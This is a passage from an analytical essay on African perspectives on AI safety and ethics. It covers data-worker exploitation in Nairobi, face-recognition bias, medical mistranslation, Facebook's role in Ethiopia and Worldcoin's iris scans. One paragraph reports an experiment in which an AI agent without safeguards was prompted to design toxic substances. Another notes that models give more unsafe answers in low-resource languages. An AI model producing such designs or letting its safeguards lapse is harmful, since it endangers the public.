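Segun and colleagues include both concerns in their definition of AI safety, which they call a scientific field that identifies and addresses "the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks and harms" of frontier AI models. The 25 authors describe themselves as researchers and practitioners from Africa. Most work at African institutions, and others are at Oxford, Cambridge, Luxembourg and a Canadian funding body. The authors include Scott Timcke, who co-wrote the essay on the stories people tell about African AI, and Abungu.

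The definition covers a broad range of harms but only frontier AI systems. Many of the harms Segun and colleagues describe come from other technology, such as police cameras, lending apps and the software social media companies use to moderate posts. A definition that covered all AI systems would fit their examples better.

They also distinguish immediate risks from remote, potentially catastrophic ones, and write almost entirely about the immediate ones. The phrase "loss of control" appears in one heading, but the text beneath it is about drones, arms trafficking, mercenaries and terrorist propaganda, not an AI system escaping human control. Existential risk is part of the definition, but they barely discuss it when describing what threatens Africa.

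This partly answers Jantina de Vries, who objected at the EthicsLab's webinar that ethics might become less critical once people treat it as part of safety. In this paper, at least, safety consists mostly of the older concerns of AI ethics, though her worry could still come true in practice. The EthicsLab account of the webinar also records the risk of assuming that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice. A welfare system could pass a safety inspection because it pays every claim correctly, and still pay too little to live on.

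Two speakers at another webinar, in September 2025, showed how much the broad definition can cover. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports that Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI described an experiment in which he prompted an AI agent that had no safeguards to design toxic substances. He concluded that such systems have great potential for misuse, and that "we don't have to wait" for a disaster before acting. A design is far from a working weapon, but his research makes it harder to assume that only Northern researchers study catastrophic risk. Timcke replied that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", and agreed with Akogo that the subject was too important for anyone to neglect.

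### What "both" leaves undecided

Showing that two aims are compatible does not settle how to divide resources between them. A regulator with ten investigators could put nine on present harms and one on frontier AI, or the reverse, and would be working on both either way.

Iluobe and Selvan decline to rank the two kinds of safety, so they don't help with this choice. But the five routes that run through existing weaknesses suggest that a government should begin with institutions it needs anyway, such as a court that can stop unlawful surveillance today and could stop a more powerful system later. Much of the remaining work on extinction is diplomacy and technical testing, which countries can share. Orembo wants a regional institute to pool scarce experts because few of Africa's 54 countries could staff one alone.

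Even then, some choices would remain. A specialist could spend a month testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, or testing whether it translates medical advice correctly into Oromo. Which test should come first depends on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone else is already working on it. Laboratories abroad often test whether models help with weapons but seldom test them in Oromo, so an African institute might do more good by starting with the translations, and someone who took existential risk very seriously could agree.

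### Who pays for the research

A sceptic might still ask whether this is an independent African position or one that effective altruists and Northern donors have paid for. Some ties to these funders exist, and Abungu and colleagues have the closest. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Abungu to run a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. It described the grant as part of its effort to build a community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. The acknowledgements in Abungu and colleagues' paper mention no grants. Its publisher, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, lists support from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from the centre's founder, Jim Balsillie.

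ILINA has similar backing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $369,000 for it from the investor Jaan Tallinn, with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as the receiving charity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abungu and colleagues thank, was one of Tallinn's advisers in that round. None of this is improper, and money from 2025 cannot have paid for a paper published in 2024. Open Philanthropy's grant was for the fellowship. Still, a sentence about it in the acknowledgements would have helped readers judge where the paper came from.

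The other two papers have looser ties to effective altruism. Iluobe and Selvan thank people at the 2026 Effective Altruism Global conference in London for inspiring further thoughts, but mention no funding. Segun and colleagues' preprint has no funding statement, but Iluobe and Selvan name its funders in their reference list as Canada's International Development Research Centre and UK aid. One of the preprint's 25 authors works at the Canadian centre. This is government money from the global North, with no visible link to effective altruism.

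Research on present harms also depends on Northern money. The same two governments fund the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists synthetic content and disinformation among the hub's concerns. An annual report from the Global Center on AI Governance lists Gates Foundation funding for research on how generative AI could help with development. The foundation is also helping to bring AI tools to African clinics, so an institute that studies the harms of AI has taken money from an organisation that promotes its use. Rejecting research because of Northern funding would rule out nearly all of the African literature on both sides.

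The tie to effective altruism is more specific, because those donors hold a view on the question in dispute. One way to judge its effect is to check how much of the argument depends on that view. Abungu and colleagues mention the loss of all future generations once, when they discuss extinction, and their claims about jobs, wars and dictators do not depend on it.

Funding probably influences what people study more than what they conclude. On its Manifund fundraising page, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA asks donors to fund stipends of $12,000 each, in line with other fellowships on existential risk, so that talented Africans can learn about the subject and perhaps make a career in it. Those who accept may sincerely come to believe that existential risk is important, and they may be right. But a graduate in Nairobi who would rather study lending apps also needs a stipend.

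## Evidence on exploitation in data work

Journalists, lawyers and a psychiatrist have gathered detailed evidence in Nairobi about one present harm, the exploitation of data workers. These workers label, rate and moderate content so that companies can train AI systems and keep them usable. The present-harms-first critique depends partly on how good this evidence is.

### From the AI company to the worker

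Technology companies often outsource data work. The client pays a fee to a firm that hires the workers, sets their shifts and pays them out of that fee. Meta uses this arrangement in Kenya, according to SOMO's *Kenya*. Sama, a San Francisco firm with a large office in Nairobi, is Meta's best-known contractor there and has also labelled data for Google and Microsoft.

The subcontracting chain often crosses several borders. The African Content Moderators Union and Personaldata.io, a Swiss non-profit, traced the flow of work out of 39 African countries. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, most of the subcontractors they found were in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and only four were in Africa. The clients included Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. A worker with a complaint may therefore have an employer in one country and a client in another.

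Some data workers label passages, pictures or recordings with a category, so that software can learn the category from many examples. Others moderate content, deciding whether posts break a platform's rules, and others correct or rate a chatbot's answers. Most of the Kenyan lawsuits concern Facebook moderation, which would exist without frontier AI. The evidence about ChatGPT is more directly relevant to the dispute, but it comes from far fewer people.

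### The people who labelled text for ChatGPT

The evidence on exploitation in data work comes mainly from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo's (2023) investigation for TIME magazine. GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, often produced violent, sexist and racist text because it was trained on text from the internet. OpenAI wanted a second system to detect such text and filter it out before users saw it. From November 2021, it sent tens of thousands of passages, some describing child abuse, torture and suicide, to Sama, whose workers labelled them. OpenAI confirmed that these workers contributed to a tool it later built into ChatGPT.

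Four of the roughly three dozen people on the project spoke to Perrigo anonymously, and he read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. Sama disputed much of what the workers said.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

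The evidence on pay is the most solid because Perrigo saw payslips. Sama would not tell him which jobs paid near the top of its range. The workload figure depends on three workers' memories. The number of passages made a large difference to how hard the job was, since a person with 250 to label had about two minutes for each, while a person with 70 had nearly eight. Some passages ran to more than 1,000 words.

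All four workers described lasting psychological harm. People who agree to talk to a reporter may be worse off than their colleagues, so these four may not be typical of the other thirty or so. But Sama told staff that it was ending the work because it no longer wanted to expose them to such content.

OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Critics often quote this gap as though Sama kept the difference as profit. Sama replied that the fee also paid for its premises, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. That is a reasonable point, but Sama did not publish its costs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fee was profit. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

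The project ended early, after OpenAI asked Sama to collect violent and sexual images as well. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect such material and had not opened it. Sama said it cancelled all its work for OpenAI because some of the requested categories were illegal. But four employees remembered their managers saying the reason was TIME's earlier exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

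### Was it a good job by local standards?

Perrigo reported that Sama advertises its AI work as ethical and says it has helped over 50,000 people escape poverty. Facebook says it requires contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". They argue that these jobs should be compared with others in Nairobi, not with jobs in California.

Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but a Nairobi receptionist was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour. Sama's most junior labellers, who made up most of the team, took home less, between $1.32 and $1.44. The comparison slightly understates Sama's pay if the receptionist's figure is before tax, as minimum wages usually are. Even so, Sama, which advertises its ethics, paid these labellers close to a receptionist's minimum wage for work that included reading about child abuse.

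Facebook's moderators earned more than the labellers. Some told the Associated Press that they received 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, Newsday reported, nearly three times the labellers' basic salary of 21,000 shillings. Sama's case is stronger on the moderators' pay, and some of its workers valued the income. When managers told the labellers that the OpenAI project was over, one recalled answering that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work, and others lost their jobs.

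The moderators answer that they were paid far less than people doing the same job elsewhere. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni (2026) reports their allegation that moderators abroad earn $18 to $20 an hour and those in Kenya about $2.20. Living costs explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. The moderators also say that nobody warned them about what they would see. One man, recruited in 2019, said that his interview was about getting to know him as a person. On his first day he watched footage of militants making five bound men dig their own graves and then killing them.

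The argument about warning seems to me better than the argument about wages abroad. A job can pay more than any alternative and still exploit workers if the employer knows the work may injure them and they find out only after they have come to depend on the salary. If Sama did hide the danger, workers' acceptance of the job is weak evidence that the terms were fair.

### The medical reports

Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined 140 of the former Facebook moderators who are suing Meta and its contractors, about a year after they had stopped the work, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. Odongo (2026) reports in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that 81% of those evaluated had severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Many also had depression or anxiety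 disorders, and at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or sleeping pills.

The people he examined were claimants, who had a financial interest in the diagnosis and may have joined the suit because they were ill. That limits what the 81% figure can show about moderators in general, but it matters less for this workplace. He diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress in about 113 of the 140 people he examined. Even if none of the claimants he did not examine had it, about three in five of the roughly 185 claimants would. Sama cut about 200 jobs when it stopped moderating Facebook content in 2023. If most of the claimants came from that group, they made up most of the workforce.

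Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause of the moderators' illness. But nobody appears to have examined them before they started, and his figures lack a comparison group, such as Nairobi office workers of the same age. Some moderators also had ties to the wars they were watching. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes one who saw his friends' faces within weeks of starting. Someone like that might have suffered trauma without the job, though the job surely made it worse.

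Four moderators developed a fear of clustered holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies on screen. This supports Kanyanya's conclusion, since it is hard to think of another cause for the fear.

According to court documents, moderators at first had 70 seconds to review an item, find any violation and label it, and managers later cut this to 50. The documents also describe confidentiality agreements that stopped many moderators from telling their families, or even a therapist, what they had seen. Meta, Sama and Majorel, the Luxembourg firm that took over the contract, deny the claims and say that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health. Odongo's article mixes pay figures from two lawsuits. It gives both 21,000 shillings a month and $2.20 an hour, which could describe the same person only if she worked about 74 hours a month.

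### Four years in court

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. A larger group sued in March 2023. They say Sama dismissed them for trying to organise a union, and that Majorel then refused to hire them. Sama says it chose to leave moderation and concentrate on labelling images.

Much of the case so far has been about whether Kenyan courts can hear it against Meta, which argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", partly because, according to Conflict of Laws, they used Facebook's own software. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) describes this as probably the first ruling of its kind in the world. Foxglove is a British non-profit that supports the claimants, so it has reason to present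 the ruling as a landmark.

The two sides agreed to mediation that August, but the talks collapsed in October, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Meta could face trial over the dismissals, MyJoyOnline reported. The labour court joined the two petitions and, in April 2026, ordered a Meta executive and several people who had given evidence for Sama to face cross-examination. The claimants accuse the executive of misleading the court by denying that Meta had any part in hiring or dismissing moderators. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a hearing date. Meta's role is therefore still disputed despite the ruling on the "true employer", and the claims of forced labour, trafficking and psychological injury have yet to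 be tried. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers were still seeking accountability in November.

A newer suit is more closely connected to AI. In August 2026 Muthoni reported that thirty former Sama workers were suing over recordings they had labelled for Meta, including footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses. They say that the material included sexual content, violence and child abuse, and that Sama made them redundant after news of the project leaked. No court has tested these allegations. Muthoni reports that the workers want 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, but thirty payments of 100 million would total 3 billion.

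### A Bill that makes the contractor answer

Kenya's Parliament has been considering a bill on liability for outsourced workers' claims, reproduced in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024). Clause 10 would count people who work for outsourcing companies as employees, whether they work remotely or on site. Clause 11 would make the outsourcing company responsible for any claim an employee brings about the contract of service, and bar it from arguing in its defence that someone else benefited from the work. The clause does not specify whether the client can also be liable.

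TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* treats the proposed law as a tougher rule for employers and quotes a commercial lawyer who worries that it might deter investors. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* reported that moderators and the Data Labelers Association, led by Joan Kinyua, see it as protecting Meta from lawsuits and campaigned against it in August 2025.

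Both readings could be right. The Bill would make it easier for workers to win against Sama, but it would also give Meta a new argument that Parliament had decided who should answer for outsourced workers. A court might reject that argument, especially in claims about trafficking or constitutional rights, which go beyond the contract. It matters which company has to pay, because workers could win against a contractor of Sama's size and never collect the money. At recent exchange rates, the thirty workers are asking for about $28 million, while the Facebook moderation contract that Sama gave up in 2023 was worth $3.9 million.

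Opponents say the Bill followed industry pressure. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they cite a speech of 9 December 2024 in which, they say, President William Ruto promised to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The printed Bill is dated 11 November, a month earlier, so the speech cannot have prompted it. The speech may still show what the government hoped the Bill would do.

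The Senate gave the Bill its third reading in August 2025. In June 2026 the High Court refused to stop it, ruling that it could not yet judge a proposal that might still change (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). By July, the National Assembly's majority leader was defending clause 10 to lawmakers (allAfrica, 2026, *Kenya*). Mzalendo, which tracks Kenyan legislation, records no presidential assent, so for now the liability of clients rests on general employment law and the rulings in the moderators' case. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that fought the Bill in court, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

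### Is there more of this work, or less?

In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama called such changes standard in its industry. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, Equidem accuses Meta of cutting its ties to avoid accountability. The layoffs came in the same month as the order to testify, which fits that accusation, but Meta could also have had ordinary commercial reasons.

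One firm's layoffs cannot show what is happening across Africa, and job advertisements are a poor guide too. The journalists Arends and Cleary (2026) spent a year investigating online platforms that pay people per task to correct or rate a chatbot's answers, for *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers*. On one day in May 2025, the platform Outlier had more than 42,000 jobs advertised on LinkedIn. Yet workers in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya told them that they had joined such platforms and then waited months for a task, earning nothing. Arends and Cleary argue that the platforms recruit far more people than they need in order to impress clients and investors. One platform, Mindrift, has written openly about preparing experts in advance in case a client asks for fifty of them.

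They first suspected that platforms used recruitment tests to get free training data, but dropped the idea when they learned that the tests were standardised. That makes their reporting easier to trust, though their essay gives neither the number of workers they interviewed nor figures to support its claim that wages are below subsistence.

The workers are asking for safer work and fair pay, not for Sama's clients to be left without a contractor. A client that can move a contract whenever workers sue has little reason to offer either. A single country that raises its standards may also lose the work to another, which may be the best argument for organising across borders, as the African Content Moderators Union is trying to do.

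### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is strong for Sama's Nairobi office, because payslips, contracts, court filings and medical examinations are broadly consistent. It is much weaker for the rest of the continent. The union's map covers 39 countries, but it shows where work goes, not what the work pays or how many people it harms. Equidem's worker study, *Scroll. Click. Suffer.*, describes moderators and data labellers as structurally precarious. This fits the Nairobi evidence but does not show how many African data workers work in conditions like Sama's.

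It would be difficult to find out how common the reported conditions are across data work. Researchers who recruit through a union tend to hear more from people with grievances, while those who recruit through an employer miss workers who were dismissed. A fair sample would require a list of everyone who does the work, but companies hold those lists, OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, and many workers have signed agreements that forbid them to talk. This secrecy makes the harm harder to measure, which is a reason for regulators to demand the records, but it is not evidence that conditions elsewhere are as bad.

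### Safety work and the people who do it

The labellers' case suggests that data work and AI safety overlap. OpenAI said that classifying harmful text was a necessary step in making its systems safer. A toxicity filter does little to stop an advanced system from escaping control, but Abungu and colleagues warn that raters' mistakes can reinforce bad behaviour in a model. A moderator with 50 seconds for each decision will probably make more mistakes than one with five minutes. People who fear catastrophe therefore have a self-interested reason to want raters to be well paid, healthy and unhurried.

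None of this shows that extinction warnings caused the neglect of data workers. The labelling for OpenAI ended in March 2022, a year before the pause letter. The obstacles in Kenya since then have been Meta's objections to being tried there, failed settlement talks, postponed rulings, confidentiality agreements and a government anxious to keep foreign investors. An American or European regulator might have done more for these workers if fewer people had talked about extinction, but the evidence from Kenya cannot show whether that is true.

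## Evidence on biased systems and data extraction

Most of the evidence on data work comes from one contractor's office in Nairobi. Evidence on the other two harms critics name, biased systems and data extraction, is more scattered. Engineers have measured bias precisely, but mostly in American and British tests of face recognition. The best-documented case of data extraction is from Kenya.

### How systems fail on unfamiliar people

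A face-recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how alike two lists are. If the score passes a threshold the operator chose, the system reports a match. During training it learns which features tell people apart. If most of the training photographs show Europeans, it may become good at separating Europeans while giving two unrelated Ugandans similar numbers. More pairs of Ugandan strangers then pass the threshold, and each of these mistaken matches is a false positive. A false negative occurs when the system fails to match two photographs of the same person, often because one picture is poor, such as when the camera underexposed dark skin.

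Translation software learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Most studies of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, have used fewer than 20,000 pairs, according to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025). A model trained on so little text may translate a word only in its everyday sense. It may also confuse Tigrinya with Amharic, which uses the same script, as *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) points out.

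Credit scoring can fail in a similar way. A lender's model learns from people who have payslips and past loans. A market trader who has paid her suppliers in cash for twenty years has neither, so the model may rate her as a bad risk or be unable to rate her at all. Orembo warns of this exclusion but gives no figures for it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that economic research on AI concentrates on advanced economies, large firms and formal work, which leaves out most of the people Orembo has in mind. The argument about credit is plausible, but it is based on much less measurement than the arguments about faces and languages.

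### What the face-recognition tests found

In December 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, published tests of how well face-recognition algorithms worked for different groups. False positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Some algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern in false positives, which supports the explanation that the differences come from training data.

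The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies that sell such systems, replied that a hundredfold difference can sound worse than it is. Outside Somalia, it said, nearly all the comparisons between people from particular countries gave false-match rates below 1%. This is a fair point about some uses of the technology but not others. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs of strangers from one group and 3 in every 1,000 pairs from another. A bank that compares each customer with one stored photograph would accept an impostor from the second group about once in 333 attempts, which may be tolerable if it also asks for a PIN. Police who compare a suspect with a million photographs of people from the same group would get about 30 false matches for the first group and 3,000 for the second, and they would get 10,000 at a rate of 1%.

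This calculation assumes that the police system compares the suspect with each photograph in turn. Some systems search differently, and NIST warns in *FRTE Demographics* that they need separate tests. NIST still publishes a table comparing false-match rates for East African and East European faces, last updated in March 2025, so it evidently does not consider the problem solved.

In recent British tests, racial bias in facial recognition varied by system. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a test of the software that police used to search their national database. At a low threshold setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office said that it had since bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera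 use after study finds racial bias* reports that one suggested cause of the bias in Essex's live cameras was that the developers had trained the algorithm too heavily on Black faces. In a separate national test of the same technology, the system was most likely to match Black men correctly, though that difference was not statistically significant.

The 2019 figures therefore cannot show how accurate a camera in Kampala is today. Nor can the number of arrests that Ugandan police credit to their cameras, because it does not show how many suspects the system identified correctly. Greater accuracy would protect people who merely resemble a suspect, but it would also help the police find the activists they are looking for. Fixing the bias would therefore not remove the main objection to the cameras.

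The hundredfold gap in false positives is also often the wrong figure for identity schemes. If a welfare office uses face recognition to confirm who is collecting a payment, a false positive lets someone else collect it, and a false negative denies it to the rightful claimant. NIST found much smaller differences between groups in false negatives. But its test photographs came from visa applications and border posts, and a village registration drive with one cheap camera and bad light could do considerably worse.

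### Insecticide for antibiotics

The United Nations panel's most alarming examples concern medicine. In Tigrinya, translation software has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. In a test sentence, it also turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides, the error Orembo cites.

These examples come from Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. The team, most of whom work at the University of California, Berkeley, used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya. Half came from World Health Organization pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge notes for patients. Native speakers rated how much harm each translation could do, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

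Some mistakes were absurd enough for a patient to notice. In Amharic, an instruction to "wean down" a medication became an aim to cut off breasts. Others would be harder to catch. The software dropped the "non" from "strict non-weight bearing", which would tell somebody with an injured leg to stand on it. It left the word "amoxicillin" out of a prescription but kept the dose. It changed pounds to kilograms without changing the number, so a patient who should have called a doctor after gaining five pounds would wait until she had gained eleven. More than 17% of the mistranslations of the discharge notes carried a high clinical risk.

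That percentage does not show how often Google Translate gets medical sentences dangerously wrong, because the study was not designed to measure this. Nigatu and colleagues wanted a wide variety of errors, so they deliberately included many sentences that came back garbled when translated into Tigrinya or Amharic and then back into English. They also chose sentences with medical terms in mind. The study is still good evidence that dangerous errors occur and of what causes them.

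Some translation errors were consistent. The software kept translating "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, whichever collection the sentence came from. A consistent error is easy to fix once somebody reports it, but until then every patient gets the same wrong word. Nigatu and colleagues also tried rewording the English first, or translating through a related language. These methods removed some errors but introduced others, and they helped little where the underlying translation was poor.

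Newer models may well do better than the version they tested. But the panel cites recent studies in which the gap between major and neglected languages is not closing. It also reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training text than in English. A safeguard that developers have tested only in English may therefore be weaker in Tigrinya, whether the request is for help with weapons or for medical advice.

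### From error rates to injured people

None of the tests so far involved a patient or a person under arrest. An error injures somebody only if it matters, someone acts on it and nobody catches it in time. The panel is surely right that such mistranslations can be life-threatening, but it doesn't identify anyone in Eritrea or Ethiopia whom they have harmed.

It does report good results in clinics. Health workers in Rwanda liked an application that gave clinical advice and translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found better outcomes from similar support in English. The Kenyan result matters more, because health workers can like a tool that doesn't help their patients. But models perform best in English, and the most important open question for the critique is whether patients would also do better with a tool that worked in Oromo or Tigrinya.

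### Facebook and the war in Ethiopia

The gravest accusation against an AI system in Africa concerns the software Facebook uses to rank posts, partly by the strength of users' predicted reactions. The United Nations panel reports that such algorithms favour polarising and emotional material. From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopian government forces and their allies fought forces from the northern region of Tigray, and Facebook carried threats against Tigrayans throughout.

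Abrham Meareg says attackers killed his father, Meareg Amare, in 2021 after threatening posts about him appeared on Facebook. He is suing Meta in Kenya with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty International researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research group. They allege that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts during the war in Ethiopia, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). They want a $2.4 billion restitution fund for victims, allAfrica reported.

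Amnesty's 2023 report, *A Death Sentence for My Father*, took its title from this killing. It concluded that Meta had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans through its ranking systems and weak moderation in Ethiopian languages. Amnesty is not neutral, since a former Amnesty researcher is one of the claimants, but this does not make its findings wrong.

Meta has replied that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement, and that it has invested heavily in people and technology to remove them, including in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. This reply addresses the complaint about moderation better than the complaint about ranking, because a company can delete many posts after it has already shown the worst ones to thousands of people.

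Meta argued that Kenyan judges could not hear a case against a company that is not registered in Kenya. Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected this argument in April 2025. He held that Kenyan courts could judge violations by content moderators who worked in Kenya, according to Capital FM's *Kenya’s High Court affirms jurisdiction over Meta violations in Ethiopia*. The ruling did not decide whether Meta was responsible. Mugambi sent the case to the Chief Justice to appoint a larger bench, and Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025).

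To prove the accusation about ranking, the claimants would have to establish that Facebook showed the posts to more people than a chronological feed would have, and connect those extra views to the violence. Outsiders can hardly prove the first point without a court order, because Meta holds the records of who saw what. The second would be difficult even with the records, because there was a war and people had other reasons to kill. If the claimants proved both, this would be by far the worst harm in the African AI ethics literature, and frontier AI would have played no part in it.

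Segun and colleagues go further and write that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened the conflict, but they don't support this claim well enough. Their source is an article about hate speech on Facebook and Telegram, and the war ended the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lawsuit is about how software ranked posts, regardless of whether people or AI wrote them.

### Worldcoin's iris scans

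People often hand over data without being exploited, but a transfer becomes extractive when it fails on some combination of consent, return and control. Consent means that people understood what they were giving and could refuse. Return means that they, or their community, receive a fair share of the value. Control means that they can later limit how others use the data or have it deleted.

Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, offers people a way to prove online that they are human. To register, they look into a metal sphere called the Orb, which scans their irises and face. Worldcoin first collected this data in Kenya in May 2021, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. When the project launched fully in 2023, more than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week, about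 a quarter of its customers worldwide. Each received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50.

In June 2022, Kenya's data protection commissioner told the companies to restrict their data processing until they could show a lawful basis for it or 60 days had passed. They replied that they would carry on. The government suspended the project in August 2023, and the commissioner cancelled the companies' registration that September. By then, the Katiba Institute and four other organisations had gone to court.

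The companies said that they had submitted an impact assessment, and that the organisations had no right to sue and should have complained to the commissioner first. Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya rejected these arguments in May 2025 in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). She noted that only people whose own data is at stake can complain to the commissioner, so the organisations had no other remedy. She found that the companies had collected biometric data without the proper registration or a valid impact assessment, and had moved data abroad without evidence that it would be safe there. Local agents had sometimes installed the app and accepted the terms on people's behalf.

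The judge held that the tokens undermined consent, because people might agree just to get them, and wrote of the companies "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". She gave the companies seven days to destroy the data under the commissioner's supervision. The commissioner confirmed the deletion in a notice of 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). That was more than eight months after the judgment and three and a half years after the first directive.

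Worldcoin clearly failed on consent and control. It gave people more in return than most companies that collect data do, since 350,000 payments of $50 come to $17.5 million. This is a problem for critics who want companies to pay Africans fairly for their data. If $50 is enough to make a poor person's consent doubtful, $500 would presumably make it more doubtful. Critics could judge consent by what people knew and whether they could later withdraw, and treat payment as a problem mainly when those conditions are missing. They could also ask companies to pay communities, so that no individual has to give up her privacy to pay the rent.

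### Who owns a language?

It is much less clear who could consent to the use of a language than to the use of an iris scan, because a language belongs to everyone who speaks it. Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for Africa, ran into this problem with a collection of texts called JW300. European researchers had compiled it from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish the same articles in hundreds of languages. For many African languages, it was among the largest sources of translated sentences. The website's terms forbade this kind of copying, the organisation refused permission, and Masakhane had to stop using the collection. A religious organisation based in the United States controlled some of the most useful text in these languages, although nobody had taken anything from their speakers in secret.

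African researchers have since written licences that try to keep more control of data in Africa. Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria led work on the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose name is Igbo for building up a community. Users in Africa and other developing countries get generous terms, while users elsewhere are asked to share the benefits. Jenalea Rajab and colleagues proposed the Esethu licence in 2025 and tried it on recordings of isiXhosa speech. Commercial users from outside Africa pay, and the money funds more data collection.

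These licences deal with return and control more directly than a one-off payment does. But they would be hard to enforce, because AI companies seldom disclose what they train on, and a dataset's owners may never learn that someone has copied it. A foreign company might also qualify for the African terms by opening a small office in Nairobi.

Restricting data extraction can make bias harder to fix, because the remedy is usually more data. Google Translate is bad at Tigrinya partly because it was trained on too little Tigrinya text, and a licence that keeps such text away from large companies could let mistranslations like the insecticides in the discharge notes persist. Anyone who cares about both bias and extraction has to decide how much access to give up in exchange for control. Charging companies for a licence is a reasonable compromise as long as they will pay, but they may go without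 the data for small languages with few customers.

### Who does the measuring

American and British institutions produced all the face-recognition figures above, and the discharge notes came from Boston. Orembo argues that countries that cannot test imported systems must depend on evidence from elsewhere. In 2025 Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states in one survey had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that the continent had no AI safety institute. They want an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

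The existing cases come disproportionately from Kenya. The moderators sued Meta there, a Kenyan court ordered Worldcoin's data destroyed, and an Ethiopian has to go there to seek damages for his father's death. Kenya has a data protection commissioner, organisations that know how to bring a case, judges willing to hear it and reporters who cover the result. At present nobody can tell whether a country without these has worse harms that go unrecorded, or fewer harms because fewer people there use these systems.

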